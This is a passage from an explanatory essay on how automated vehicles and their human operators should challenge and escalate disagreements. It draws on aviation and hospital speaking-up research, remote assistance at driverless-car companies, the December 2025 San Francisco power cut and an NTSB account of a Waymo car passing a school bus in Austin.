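| What the challenger cannot observe | "The scanner cannot distinguish steam from a solid object, or detect a person inside it." | "The camera does not show whether the cloud is solid or what is inside it." |
| The question | "What is the white cloud, and can you see the ground behind it?" | "Has the object's outline changed since the first scan?" |
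| The time left | "Another truck needs this lane in 4 minutes." | "The worker leaves for another job in 5 minutes." |
| What happens without an answer | "Truck 7 stays stopped." | "Nobody enters the lane, and Truck 7 stays stopped." |

Repeating the instruction catches orders that went to the wrong vehicle, like the one the trainee controller gave to flight 907. Stating what the challenger can't observe tells the operator which fact to supply. Otherwise she might assume that the scanner has already ruled out a person in the steam. The time left lets her decide which of several challenges to answer first. The last part matters because she may be busy or away from her desk. If the truck drove on after a minute of silence, she could cause a collision without making a decision.

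Six parts are too many for an emergency. TCAS gives pilots one or two words, "climb" or "descend, descend", and pilots learn the rest in training. A company that needs commands this short has to decide in advance what each one means and what the recipient must do.

### The full exchange

The operator answers the truck's challenge with "steam from the valve" and "ground not visible". The truck's software repeats her answer and adds the consequence: "Steam from the valve, ground not visible. Truck 7 stays stopped until you report that the ground is visible." After 40 seconds the steam thins, and she reports, "Ground visible, lane empty, continue to Bay 12." The scanner no longer registers an object, which matches her report. The screen shows "Lane 3 empty, continuing to Bay 12", and the truck drives on.

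When she is the challenger, the software compares its scans and replies, "The outline has moved by up to 60 centimetres in 30 seconds." Steam drifts, unlike a parked trailer, so she has good evidence that there is nothing to clear. The truck still waits, because somebody could be standing in the steam. If the valve were shut and the white shape were a trailer wrapped in sheeting, the software would reply, "Outline unchanged", and she would learn that her explanation was probably wrong.

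Both answers give the challenger new information. The operator contributes her knowledge of the valve and the view from her camera, and the truck contributes measurements she can't make by eye. An answer such as "ignore it, the scanner always does that" contains only a conclusion, and it doesn't show whether she reached that conclusion tonight or last month. An answer can also repeat evidence the challenger already has. If she replies "solid object" because the truck's own display shows a red box there, her agreement adds no evidence, just as two flags from one smudge on an X-ray count as only one. It therefore helps if she names the source of each observation, such as the camera, the maintenance schedule or a worker on the spot.

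### Read-back and reason codes

In a *read-back*, the recipient of an instruction repeats it, and the issuer listens and corrects any difference. Pilots do this with controllers' instructions, and hospital teams use the same routine, which they call *closed-loop communication*. Read-backs work well against mishearing but less well against an instruction that was wrong from the start, because the issuer hears what he expects to hear. For example, the read-back by flight 907's crew did not expose the trainee controller's mistake.

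A read-back catches more of these mistakes if it includes what will happen as well as the words of the order. For example, "Continuing to Bay 12 through an object 8 metres ahead" gives the operator a reason to reconsider, while "Continuing to Bay 12" only repeats what she said.

A *reason code* is a menu item that someone picks to justify going ahead despite a challenge. The Alabama hospital's allergy alerts required a reason, and doctors admitted to picking a meaningless one. A menu is easy to defeat if it has a default, or if every choice leads to the same result. The yard's menu should therefore have no default and should list observations, such as "worker on site reports lane empty", instead of attitudes, such as "operator judgement". It also needs a "can't tell" option that keeps the truck stopped. Different codes should have different effects, so that picking a false one has consequences.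 For example, choosing "worker on site" could send that worker a request to confirm.

### Scripts that people use with each other

Pilots and medical staff have had scripts for challenging each other for decades. They deal mainly with a subordinate who sees a danger but is reluctant to contradict a superior. Most of them are forms of *graded assertiveness*, in which the speaker starts mildly and becomes more direct if nothing changes. One common version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A junior operator who sees a senior colleague about to send the truck into the steam might go through them like this:

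| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks about the possible problem | "Is anyone working near the valve tonight?" |
| Alert | States the danger | "We can't see the ground behind that steam, and people are walking to the gate." |
| Challenge | Asks for a specific change | "Please hold the truck until somebody has checked." |
| Emergency | Orders or takes action | "Stop the truck!", while pressing the stop button |

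A shorter script from hospitals uses three key words, "concerned, uncomfortable, safety". The speaker says "I'm concerned that we can't see the ground", then "I'm uncomfortable sending the truck in", and finally "This is a safety issue." The words are useful because everyone on the team has learned the order, so a listener who hears "uncomfortable" knows the speaker has already tried once.

The *two-challenge rule* requires someone who sees a danger to raise it a second time if the first attempt gets no adequate response. In the aviation version, the co-pilot may take over if the second challenge also fails. According to a workshop report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), aviation developed the rule after accidents in which co-pilots had not challenged captains successfully. The workshop's speakers also listed reasons for staying silent, including not knowing what to say,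 expecting someone else to speak and feeling pressure to keep work moving. A script helps most with the first of these, but it can't reduce the pressure to keep work moving.

Medical trainers often pair the rule with *advocacy and inquiry*. The speaker states what she has seen and why it worries her, then asks how the other person sees it. A clinician writing on the medical site KevinMD (2013) describes asking surgeons an explicit question after a patient's blood pressure dropped during an operation. The patient was not bleeding, but the surgeons searched with the question in mind and found a retractor blocking the return of blood to the heart. The challenge was useful because it made them look, so the clinician did not need the right diagnosis. This is a single case and can't show how often explicit questions work. The clinician adds that people who notice something wrong more often stay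 silent or hint at it with an oblique question.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training in these techniques helps. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared anaesthesia residents (doctors in specialist training) who had learned ways to challenge a supervisor's decision with residents who had received only general teamwork training. The first group performed better in a simulated emergency. Both groups had been trained, so the difference probably comes from the specific techniques and not just from extra attention. A simulation can't show whether the residents would speak up as readily to their own supervisor a year later.

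### Do people fail to speak, or to listen?

These scripts assume that accidents happen because someone stayed silent. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) checked this against the cockpit recordings of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation and marked those in which a crew member raised a hazard. They then noted whether, in the next three turns, the others ignored the concern, disagreed, agreed or acted on it.

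Crews raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and did so in an average of 14% of their speaking turns, so silence can't be the whole explanation. Crews responded poorly to concerns more than once in 33 accidents, but in 82 every response was favourable, so poor listening doesn't explain most of the accidents either. For example, an American military crew noticed a flock of birds and agreed that there were a lot of them, but did not react in time, and 24 people died. A Scandinavian crew knew that their engines were failing but could do nothing, because the engines had sucked in ice from the wings.

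The recordings do show crew members failing to listen. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light on the ground. In another cockpit, the first officer said "I hate the altitude jumping around" and that watching it gave him a headache. The captain, who was trying to see the ground, did not respond, and the aircraft crashed because it was flying too low. The first officer had complained about the instrument without mentioning the danger, so his wording may have been partly to blame. Under the four-step script, he would have added that they might be too low and should climb.

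We can't tell from the study how much the wording matters, because the researchers did not rate how forcefully each person spoke. They counted a crew as having spoken up if the recording contained even one hint. Noort and colleagues also had no recordings of near misses or normal flights, so the dataset leaves out every crew whose warning prevented an accident. The fact that someone spoke up in nearly all the accidents therefore doesn't show that speaking up fails to prevent them.

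From about 1981, airlines introduced *crew resource management*, which trains crews to work as a team. In later accidents, crews responded better to concerns but raised them in a smaller share of speaking turns. A likely reason is that people who get a proper answer don't have to repeat themselves. The same selection also complicates this trend, because the training may have prevented accidents on the flights where it worked best, and those flights would be missing from the data.

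Some concerns are mistaken, so crews can't prevent accidents just by agreeing with every one. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) takes this into account by sorting responses into six kinds. Four count as engagement: carrying out what the speaker wants, declining with good reason, asking a question, and adding to the shared understanding of the situation. The other two are dismissal and *token listening*, in which the listener agrees in words but acts as if nobody had spoken, as when an operator types "noted" and leaves her order unchanged. Three coders who independently applied the method to 110 transcripts from crashes and near misses agreed well overall (0.77, where 1 is perfect), but less well on declining, dismissal and token listening, which were rare.

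One of its cases shows how an accurate answer can leave a mistake uncorrected. The crew of Air Canada flight 759 had lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. They told the controller that they could see lights on the runway, and he assured them that nobody else was on it. This was true, but the crew needed to know that they were not aimed at the runway. The pilots of a waiting aircraft could see this and called out that flight 759 was on the taxiway, and the controller told the crew to abort the landing. In the terms used for the truck, the crew had reported conflicting evidence but had asked a question based on their own wrong assumption. A better challenge would have been, "We see lights ahead. Are we lined up with the runway?"

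There is still little research on listening. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, reviewed the literature and found 36 different terms or definitions for responses to safety concerns, most of which explained the responses by the listener's motives. Only two of the 46 empirical studies they examined measured natural behaviour. The rest used methods such as surveys and hypothetical cases, in which people may not accurately describe how they react under pressure. The largest newer analysis, in Pandolfo's doctoral thesis *Safety listening* (2025), covers 412 aviation incidents. It found that listening helped crews regain an accurate picture of the situation, and that regaining it made the outcome less severe. This fits the case for observations over permissions, though incidents differ in so many ways that the link may not be entirely causal.

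### Telling people what the system cannot observe

All the evidence from cockpits and operating theatres concerns people challenging other people. However, experiments with people working with software support one part of the truck's message, the line about what the challenger can't observe.

Holstein and colleagues asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses with the help of a model. Participants saw eight features of each house, but the researchers withheld three of them from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of materials and finish. One group got no prompt about the missing features. A second group was told about them once, at the start. A third group was also reminded with every house, and the missing features were highlighted. Everyone learned the true prices of the first 12 houses and then predicted the other 12 without feedback.

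Constant reminders led participants with a lot of experience browsing for homes, who had tended to disregard the model, to combine its prediction with the features it lacked. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On average, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with one prompt and $20,200 with constant reminders.

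The reminders may have helped little because there were only eight features, and people in every group could learn which ones mattered from feedback on the first 12 houses. An operator with several video feeds and rare feedback might benefit more, but this experiment doesn't show that.

The single prompt at the start made predictions worse among people with less experience of house prices. It may have lowered their trust in the model without helping them correct it. For the yard, this is a reason not to rely on a general warning in training that "the scanner has limitations". It is safer to include a line in each challenge that names the limitation affecting that particular cloud.

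The missing fact also has to add new information. Heating type predicted prices well by itself but improved the model's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other features already contained most of the same information. Holstein and colleagues warn that prompts about such a feature could lead people to count the same evidence twice, though their participants did not.

A challenge may work better if it shows the operator the evidence than if it gives the system's reasons. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared two aids for people using an imperfect recommender system. Of the 180 participants, some saw relevant information about the task, some got a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, some got both, and some got neither. People who saw the task information over-relied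 on the system less often and were better at identifying its mistakes. One possible reason is that the system gave a justification even when its advice was wrong. The data on people who saw only the task information, and on those who got neither aid, came from earlier experiments, so the comparison is weaker than if everyone had been randomly assigned at the same time. Still, it suggests sending the operator the scanner image along with "solid object ahead", instead of a sentence about why the software reached that conclusion.

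### Objections from a machine

People may not respond to a truck as they do to a colleague, but a company that gives its trucks the graded scripts is assuming that they will. Much of the difficulty people have in raising a concern is social. Noort and colleagues found that junior crew members were about 1.5 times less likely to raise one when their airline's country scored 50 points higher on an index of how far people accept unequal authority. A truck's software isn't under this social pressure, so it doesn't need a script to overcome reluctance.

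The strong words may also mean less when a machine sends them. When a nurse tells a surgeon that she is uncomfortable, he knows she is risking his irritation, so he can infer that she thinks the danger is serious. An operator can't infer this from a truck's message, because sending it carries no such risk. "Truck 7 is uncomfortable" is also less useful to the operator than the distance to the obstacle. A machine's message is informative only if the machine sends it selectively, like the robot's requests in Tong's warehouse.

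The yard can make strong wording informative by basing it on how often the detector's flags have been right. Suppose the looser of the two settings compared earlier also flags everything that the stricter one does. The trucks could then send a full challenge, which requires an observation, when the stricter setting flags an instruction, and a mild notice when only the looser one does. The full challenges would be justified 41% of the time. The notices would cover the looser setting's 10 extra true cases and 448 extra false ones, so they would be justified about 2% of the time. If every challenge had the same wording, the operator would know only that 8% were justified, not which ones deserved most of her attention.

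An outright refusal needs careful wording too. "Command rejected" looks like a malfunction, and an operator who thinks the truck has malfunctioned will look for a way to force it. A message that states the condition for moving gives her something useful to do: "Truck 7 will continue when the scanner registers a clear lane or a worker on site reports that nobody is in the steam."

This advice is based on reasoning, not on trials of different wordings. The experiments with robots that ask for help don't provide that evidence either. Ren and colleagues, for instance, assumed that the person would answer correctly.

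## Escalating a disagreement that is not resolved

Suppose the operator answers the truck's challenge with "steam from the valve, ground visible, lane empty", but the laser scanner still registers a solid object. The company has to decide in advance how long to keep trying to resolve the disagreement, where the truck waits in the meantime, whom to call, and who may set the truck moving again.

### When to stop asking

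A second exchange is worthwhile if it can add new information. The truck can scan again from a slightly different angle, and the operator can switch cameras. A third exchange usually repeats the first two, and an operator who has answered the same question three times will be tempted to give whatever answer ends it. The yard could allow one challenge and one follow-up, as in the two-challenge rule, and then escalate. If the operator picks "can't tell", the truck should escalate at once, because she still won't be able to see through the steam if it asks again.

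The time limit depends on when waiting becomes harmful and how long the third party needs. Suppose another truck needs the lane in four minutes. Reaching a worker by radio takes 30 seconds, his walk to the valve takes two minutes, and looking takes another 30 seconds. That leaves

4 − (0.5 + 2 + 0.5) = 1 minute

for the truck and the operator to settle the matter themselves.

When the time limit runs out, the truck should escalate the disagreement rather than drive on. A timer that released the truck would settle the disagreement in favour of moving. Holding position may be right at first but become too risky after several minutes, in which case the timer can send the truck to a better fallback state that neither side disputes, such as a marked bay ten metres back.

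### Somebody who can see something else

A supervisor, the obvious person to call, adds little if she looks at the same camera feed as the operator. In the earlier example, the operator missed 100 of the 2,000 people in every 100,000 steam clouds. Suppose the steam completely hid 90 of those 100 from the camera, and the operator overlooked the other ten, who were visible. A supervisor who spots 95% of visible people will find nine or ten of those ten and none of the 90. After both have said "go", the risk that somebody is in the steam is still about 0.09%, or 18 times the threshold for proceeding.

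A worker at the valve can check for people the operator missed by looking from the other side or shouting. If he misses only one in 25 of them, the risk falls to 0.004%, just below the threshold of 0.005%.

The yard should therefore send a dispute about facts to someone with a different view of them, or to an engineer who can shut the valve. It should call a supervisor when the dispute is about priorities, such as whether a late shipment justifies closing another lane.

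### Who may release the truck

Under the rule proposed earlier, either the operator or the scanner can stop the truck, and both must clear it before it moves. Without an exception, a faulty scanner could keep the truck stopped indefinitely. The worker's report can replace clearance from the scanner, because he has checked what the scanner can't detect. The operator shouldn't be able to release the truck alone, since she is one side of the dispute and has other trucks waiting.

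A release should cover one truck, one obstacle and a short period. A lane that was empty at 18:02 may have someone in it at 18:04, so the truck should request a new report if it hasn't set off within, say, 20 seconds. The log should record who released the truck and what that person saw.

### Stop-work authority

Many construction, chemical and offshore oil companies already use a simple version of this procedure, called *stop-work authority*. Any worker, including a contractor on her first day, may stop a job that looks dangerous. The crew makes the site safe, and a supervisor inspects the hazard with the person who raised it. They fix the problem or establish that there isn't one, and the person in charge restarts the job. If they can't agree, the work stays stopped while they call someone more senior or a safety specialist.

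One objection from anyone is enough to stop the job, so nobody has to count exchanges. Only a few people can restart the job. The company also promises not to punish anyone for stopping it in good faith, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Without that promise, a worker punished for one mistaken challenge would hesitate to make another.

Escalating a disagreement to a supervisor requires a safe way to stop work, so a crane crew lowers the load before discussing anything. It also requires a supervisor who is free to come. A supervisor can visit a single stopped job, but not 60 vehicles stopped across a city.

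### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles have a fuller procedure. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote assistance works: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Most of the companies call their remote assistance operators "agents" or "specialists".

The vehicle usually starts the contact. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who respond when one of Aurora's trucks sends a request for help, for instance at an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's letter, the company's agents don't watch the cars. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certificate, who typically spends a few seconds on it and is then free to take another. Tesla's passengers can also ask for help. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but give guidance only when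 a car requests it.

This arrangement handles challenges from the system to the operator. It is much weaker for challenges from the operator to the system, because an agent who isn't watching can't question a car that is making a mistake with high confidence. Passengers, police officers and firefighters have to raise those challenges by contacting the company themselves.

Agents mostly see what the vehicle's sensors capture. Zoox gives its staff the car's view, its audio and its planned next action. Motional gives agents the feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors, but no view of the cabin. An agent can interpret a scene better than the car's software, but a parked lorry that hides a pedestrian from the cameras also hides the pedestrian from the agent.

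The agent may answer a question, approve a plan or suggest a path. For example, a Motional car that meets a blocked pick-up area stops and sends the agent its proposed plan, and the agent may suggest two lane changes instead. The vehicle checks the advice against its own sensors and can reject it, though the Austin school-bus case casts doubt on how reliably vehicles reject bad advice. If the agent can't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to the scene, who is the first person to get a different view of it.

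The companies differ most on whether an agent may move a stuck vehicle. If a Waymo car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. According to Tesla's letter, an operator who has tried everything else may take direct control of a stationary car, if its software grants access, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this avoids waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. But direct control also allows an operator's mistake to move the car directly, which an advice-only system is meant to prevent.

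### Staffing, latency and what the companies withheld

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A US-based team handles harder tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

One agent for 43 cars may be ample on an ordinary day. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute, so if each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer more than three per ride. Waymo also says in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent replies. These figures are weak evidence that the staffing would be enough on an extraordinary day.

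Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters contain no information on how either schedule affects the quality of advice.

*Latency* here means the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects the companies' figures, some from follow-up correspondence.

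| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds | Where the agents work |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140; 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | Nevada |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States |
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
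| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California |

Markey's office treats Waymo's slower overseas connection as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote *assistance*. A car moving at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so latency is a concern when Tesla controls a car directly. Tesla gave no latency figure. When an agent only gives advice, an extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with the seconds she needs to read the request or the minutes the request may wait in a queue.

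All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles and its internal procedures, saying that disclosing them would help competitors. It argued that the raw number of requests isn't informative because the cars resolve so many themselves. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, which shows that the mix of requests changed but not whether their number did.

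None of the letters includes the number of requests that arrive per minute at the busiest times or how long each one takes, and both figures are needed to check whether a company has enough agents. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

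Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that a car in this position waits until an agent deals with its request. In the letter to Markey, by contrast, the car usually resolves the question without waiting for an answer. At a dark signal, the fallback state was "stopped at the junction", and Waymo gives no time limit in the filing.

The times below come from that filing, from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and from messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

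| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and the city sends driverless-car companies an "avoid the area" message; a Waymo car later blocks one of the crews |
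| 5:46 pm | The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texts Waymo's co-chief executive about that car |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who called about the same car is still on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some news reports mistook the stops for cars. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how often cars waited for an agent. Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city's records show first responders moving driverless cars in at least four incidents.

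The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had information that the cars and their agents lacked, such as which street an ambulance needed, but no quick way to pass it on. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The escalation route and the procedure it was meant to back up therefore failed because of the same surge.

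The mayor got through because he could text the co-chief executive directly. This can't substitute for a working hotline, since the mayor can't relay every blocked junction. SFMTA adds that dispatchers had the same problem in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text. Waymo then had six months to fix the hotline before the power cut.

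### Why requests arrive together

On an ordinary day, cars send requests for help at different times and for unrelated reasons. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the company receives 50 a minute on average, and by chance the number would exceed 75 in fewer than one minute in 1,000. The company can staff for the average plus a margin and almost never have a queue.

A power cut removes this protection because it gives every car in the area the same reason to request help. The cars run the same software, so a scene that makes one uncertain is likely to make the others uncertain too. A car that gets its answer may reach another dark signal two streets later. Stopped cars block those behind them, which may then need help as well. Any unusual event across a wide area, such as a flood or an earthquake, would have similar effects.

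This gets worse as the fleet grows. Waymo's lawyer says in the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that the company designed its confirmation rule early on, with a bias towards asking, and that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. A threshold that produces a manageable number of questions from 100 cars can produce far too many from 800.

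To see how quickly a queue builds up, assume that each request takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents then clear 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive for ten minutes, agents answer 1,400 of the 2,000 and leave 600 waiting. Even if no more arrive, the last car waits another 600/140 = 4.3 minutes. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| Assumption | Requests cleared per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Further wait for the last car |
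|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, 30 seconds a request | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 93 | 1,067 | 11.4 minutes |
| Other cities occupy half the agents | 70 | 1,300 | 18.6 minutes |
| The cars ask 30% less often | 140 | 0 | None |

A car waiting at one junction can't send a request from the next, which slows the queue's growth, but the sum leaves this out.

The rate of 200 requests a minute is also invented, and it is probably too high for San Francisco. If all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour, and each had needed an answer, the cars would have sent 117 requests a minute. Seventy agents could have kept up with that at 30 seconds per request. So if overload caused the delays, something else must have contributed. The requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or cars may have sent more than one request at each signal. Many agents may also have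 been busy with other cities, or not certified for this kind of request. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

### Overload or a lost connection?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported a different explanation. Experts suspected a loss of mobile service, which would have cut the cars off from their agents. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* later stated the loss of service as fact and also reported the company's account that the system was overwhelmed.

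In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith offers three possible explanations, all explicitly as speculation: the connection was lost, the cars rejected the agents' advice, or the company managed the queue so badly that delays grew beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. Rejected advice is a risk in any procedure that gives the vehicle the final decision. If an agent tells the car to go and it keeps rejecting the instruction, only someone at the scene can resolve the disagreement.

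Overload is the best-supported explanation, since Waymo gave it in a formal answer to its regulator and has the logs to check it. But the company also has an interest in how the public sees the failure, and the evidence available to outsiders doesn't rule out the alternatives. Most stopped cars eventually drove on, as they would have after a slow answer or after a patchy connection came back. The five-hour gap between the first dark traffic signals and the surge doesn't settle it either, because phone masts often have backup batteries, which could have run down in that time.

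The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because extra agents can't help a car that has lost contact with them. A better fallback would help in both cases. A car that could pull over before the junction when no answer came wouldn't block an ambulance, whether the cause was a long queue or a dead phone mast. Smith also noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others, so a company needs to release cars in an order that clears the road and can't treat each request as a separate problem. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, who called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars.

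### What Waymo changed

According to Waymo's filing, an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a whole region as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

An early alert helps because a queue is much easier to prevent than to clear. In the example with 200 requests a minute, only 120 cars are waiting after two minutes, and agents could answer all of them in under a minute if no more arrived. But the company has to act on the alert. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it hadn't cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. Zoox told Markey it monitors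 how busy its agents are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary, which addresses the problem earlier.

Marking a region lets staff respond to thousands of cars at once. The power is out whichever junction a car has reached, so 70 people don't need to keep confirming it. But the marking doesn't show whether a particular junction is safe to cross. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong. A car that requests confirmation less often may fail to request it when it needs to.

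Experts disagree about the solution. William Riggs, an engineering professor, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have cleared the jams if they hadn't needed human confirmation. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo's two changes mainly follow the first approach. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say how many people it had added.

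The city's emergency and fire departments also want their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, so that a fire warning would reach a car without anyone answering a phone. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to that.

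## When the operator is wrong

Three weeks after Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited too long for answers from human operators, an operator gave one of its cars in Austin a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, has published the sequence of events.

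### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account that draws on video of the scene. At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs, were out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

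1. The car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another driver passed the bus, this time on the car's side of the road.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same.

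Nobody crashed, and the car was right to stop and ask. But the agent's answer amounted to permission to drive on, and the car acted on it when it should have challenged it.

### Why one wrong answer was enough

The wording of the question was part of the problem. Requesting an observation was better than asking "Proceed?", but the question combined two facts and apparently required a yes or a no. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals, which is no reason to drive on. Separate questions about the bus, the lights and the stop arms, each with a "can't tell" option, would have shown which of these the agent meant.

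The wrong "No" sent the car past a place where children might step into the road, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus left. Even so, a single answer was enough to release the car.

The agent probably had no extra information about the bus either. Remote agents mostly see what the car's own sensors capture, so the agent was interpreting the same evidence a second time. NTSB has not published what the sensors registered, but the car's software had presumably detected something that looked like an active school bus, because the car stopped without help and the query it sent described exactly what was in front of it.

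### What a second check would have cost

Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose there are 5,000 such encounters, every one leads to a question, and a second agent spends ten seconds confirming each answer. Each car would wait ten seconds longer, and the confirmations would take about 14 hours of work a week. If school buses run about 20 hours a week, the company would need less than one extra agent during those hours.

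But a second agent has the same weakness as a supervisor who watches the yard operator's camera feed, because a van that hides the stop arms from the first agent also hides them from the second.

Waiting is a better check and needs no extra staff. Once the car has stopped for a suspected school bus, it could stay stopped after an agent's "No" until its own sensors also detected that the lights were off and the arms folded, or that the bus had left. At worst, this would delay the car for the rest of the bus's stop. If nothing had changed after a minute or two, because the bus had broken down or the software had mistaken another vehicle for one, the car could refer the question to someone with different information, such as the bus company's dispatcher.

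### What investigators have not established

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't cover what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it, or how the car's software used the answer. The order of events strongly suggests that the "No" caused the car to move, but the software might have moved it anyway.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. Only Waymo's overseas agents can work with just a local licence, and this agent was in Michigan. The bus's signals were apparently active when the car stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed what the agent saw. Cars passing between the Waymo and the bus could have briefly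 hidden the stop arms, or the agent may have answered too quickly, but no published evidence supports either possibility.

When the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave an estimate of 12 to 14 months for the final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, driverless-car safety expert Philip Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months. As of mid-November 2026, the preliminary account was still the most detailed public one.

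### Do vehicles reject dangerous advice?

Markey's office reports that all seven companies it questioned assured it that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' letters vary more than that summary suggests. Zoox makes the strongest claim, that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the person giving it had outdated images. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Nuro describes software designed to override such input. Tesla's letter makes no such explicit promise, but describes limits on remote operators, such as allowing them to take direct control only when the car is stationary.

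Waymo says in its letter that the car is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions" and that it tests this with every software release, but it gives no results. It links to an example video in which a car waits to follow an agent's suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Motional gives a similar example, in which there is an object in the planned path.

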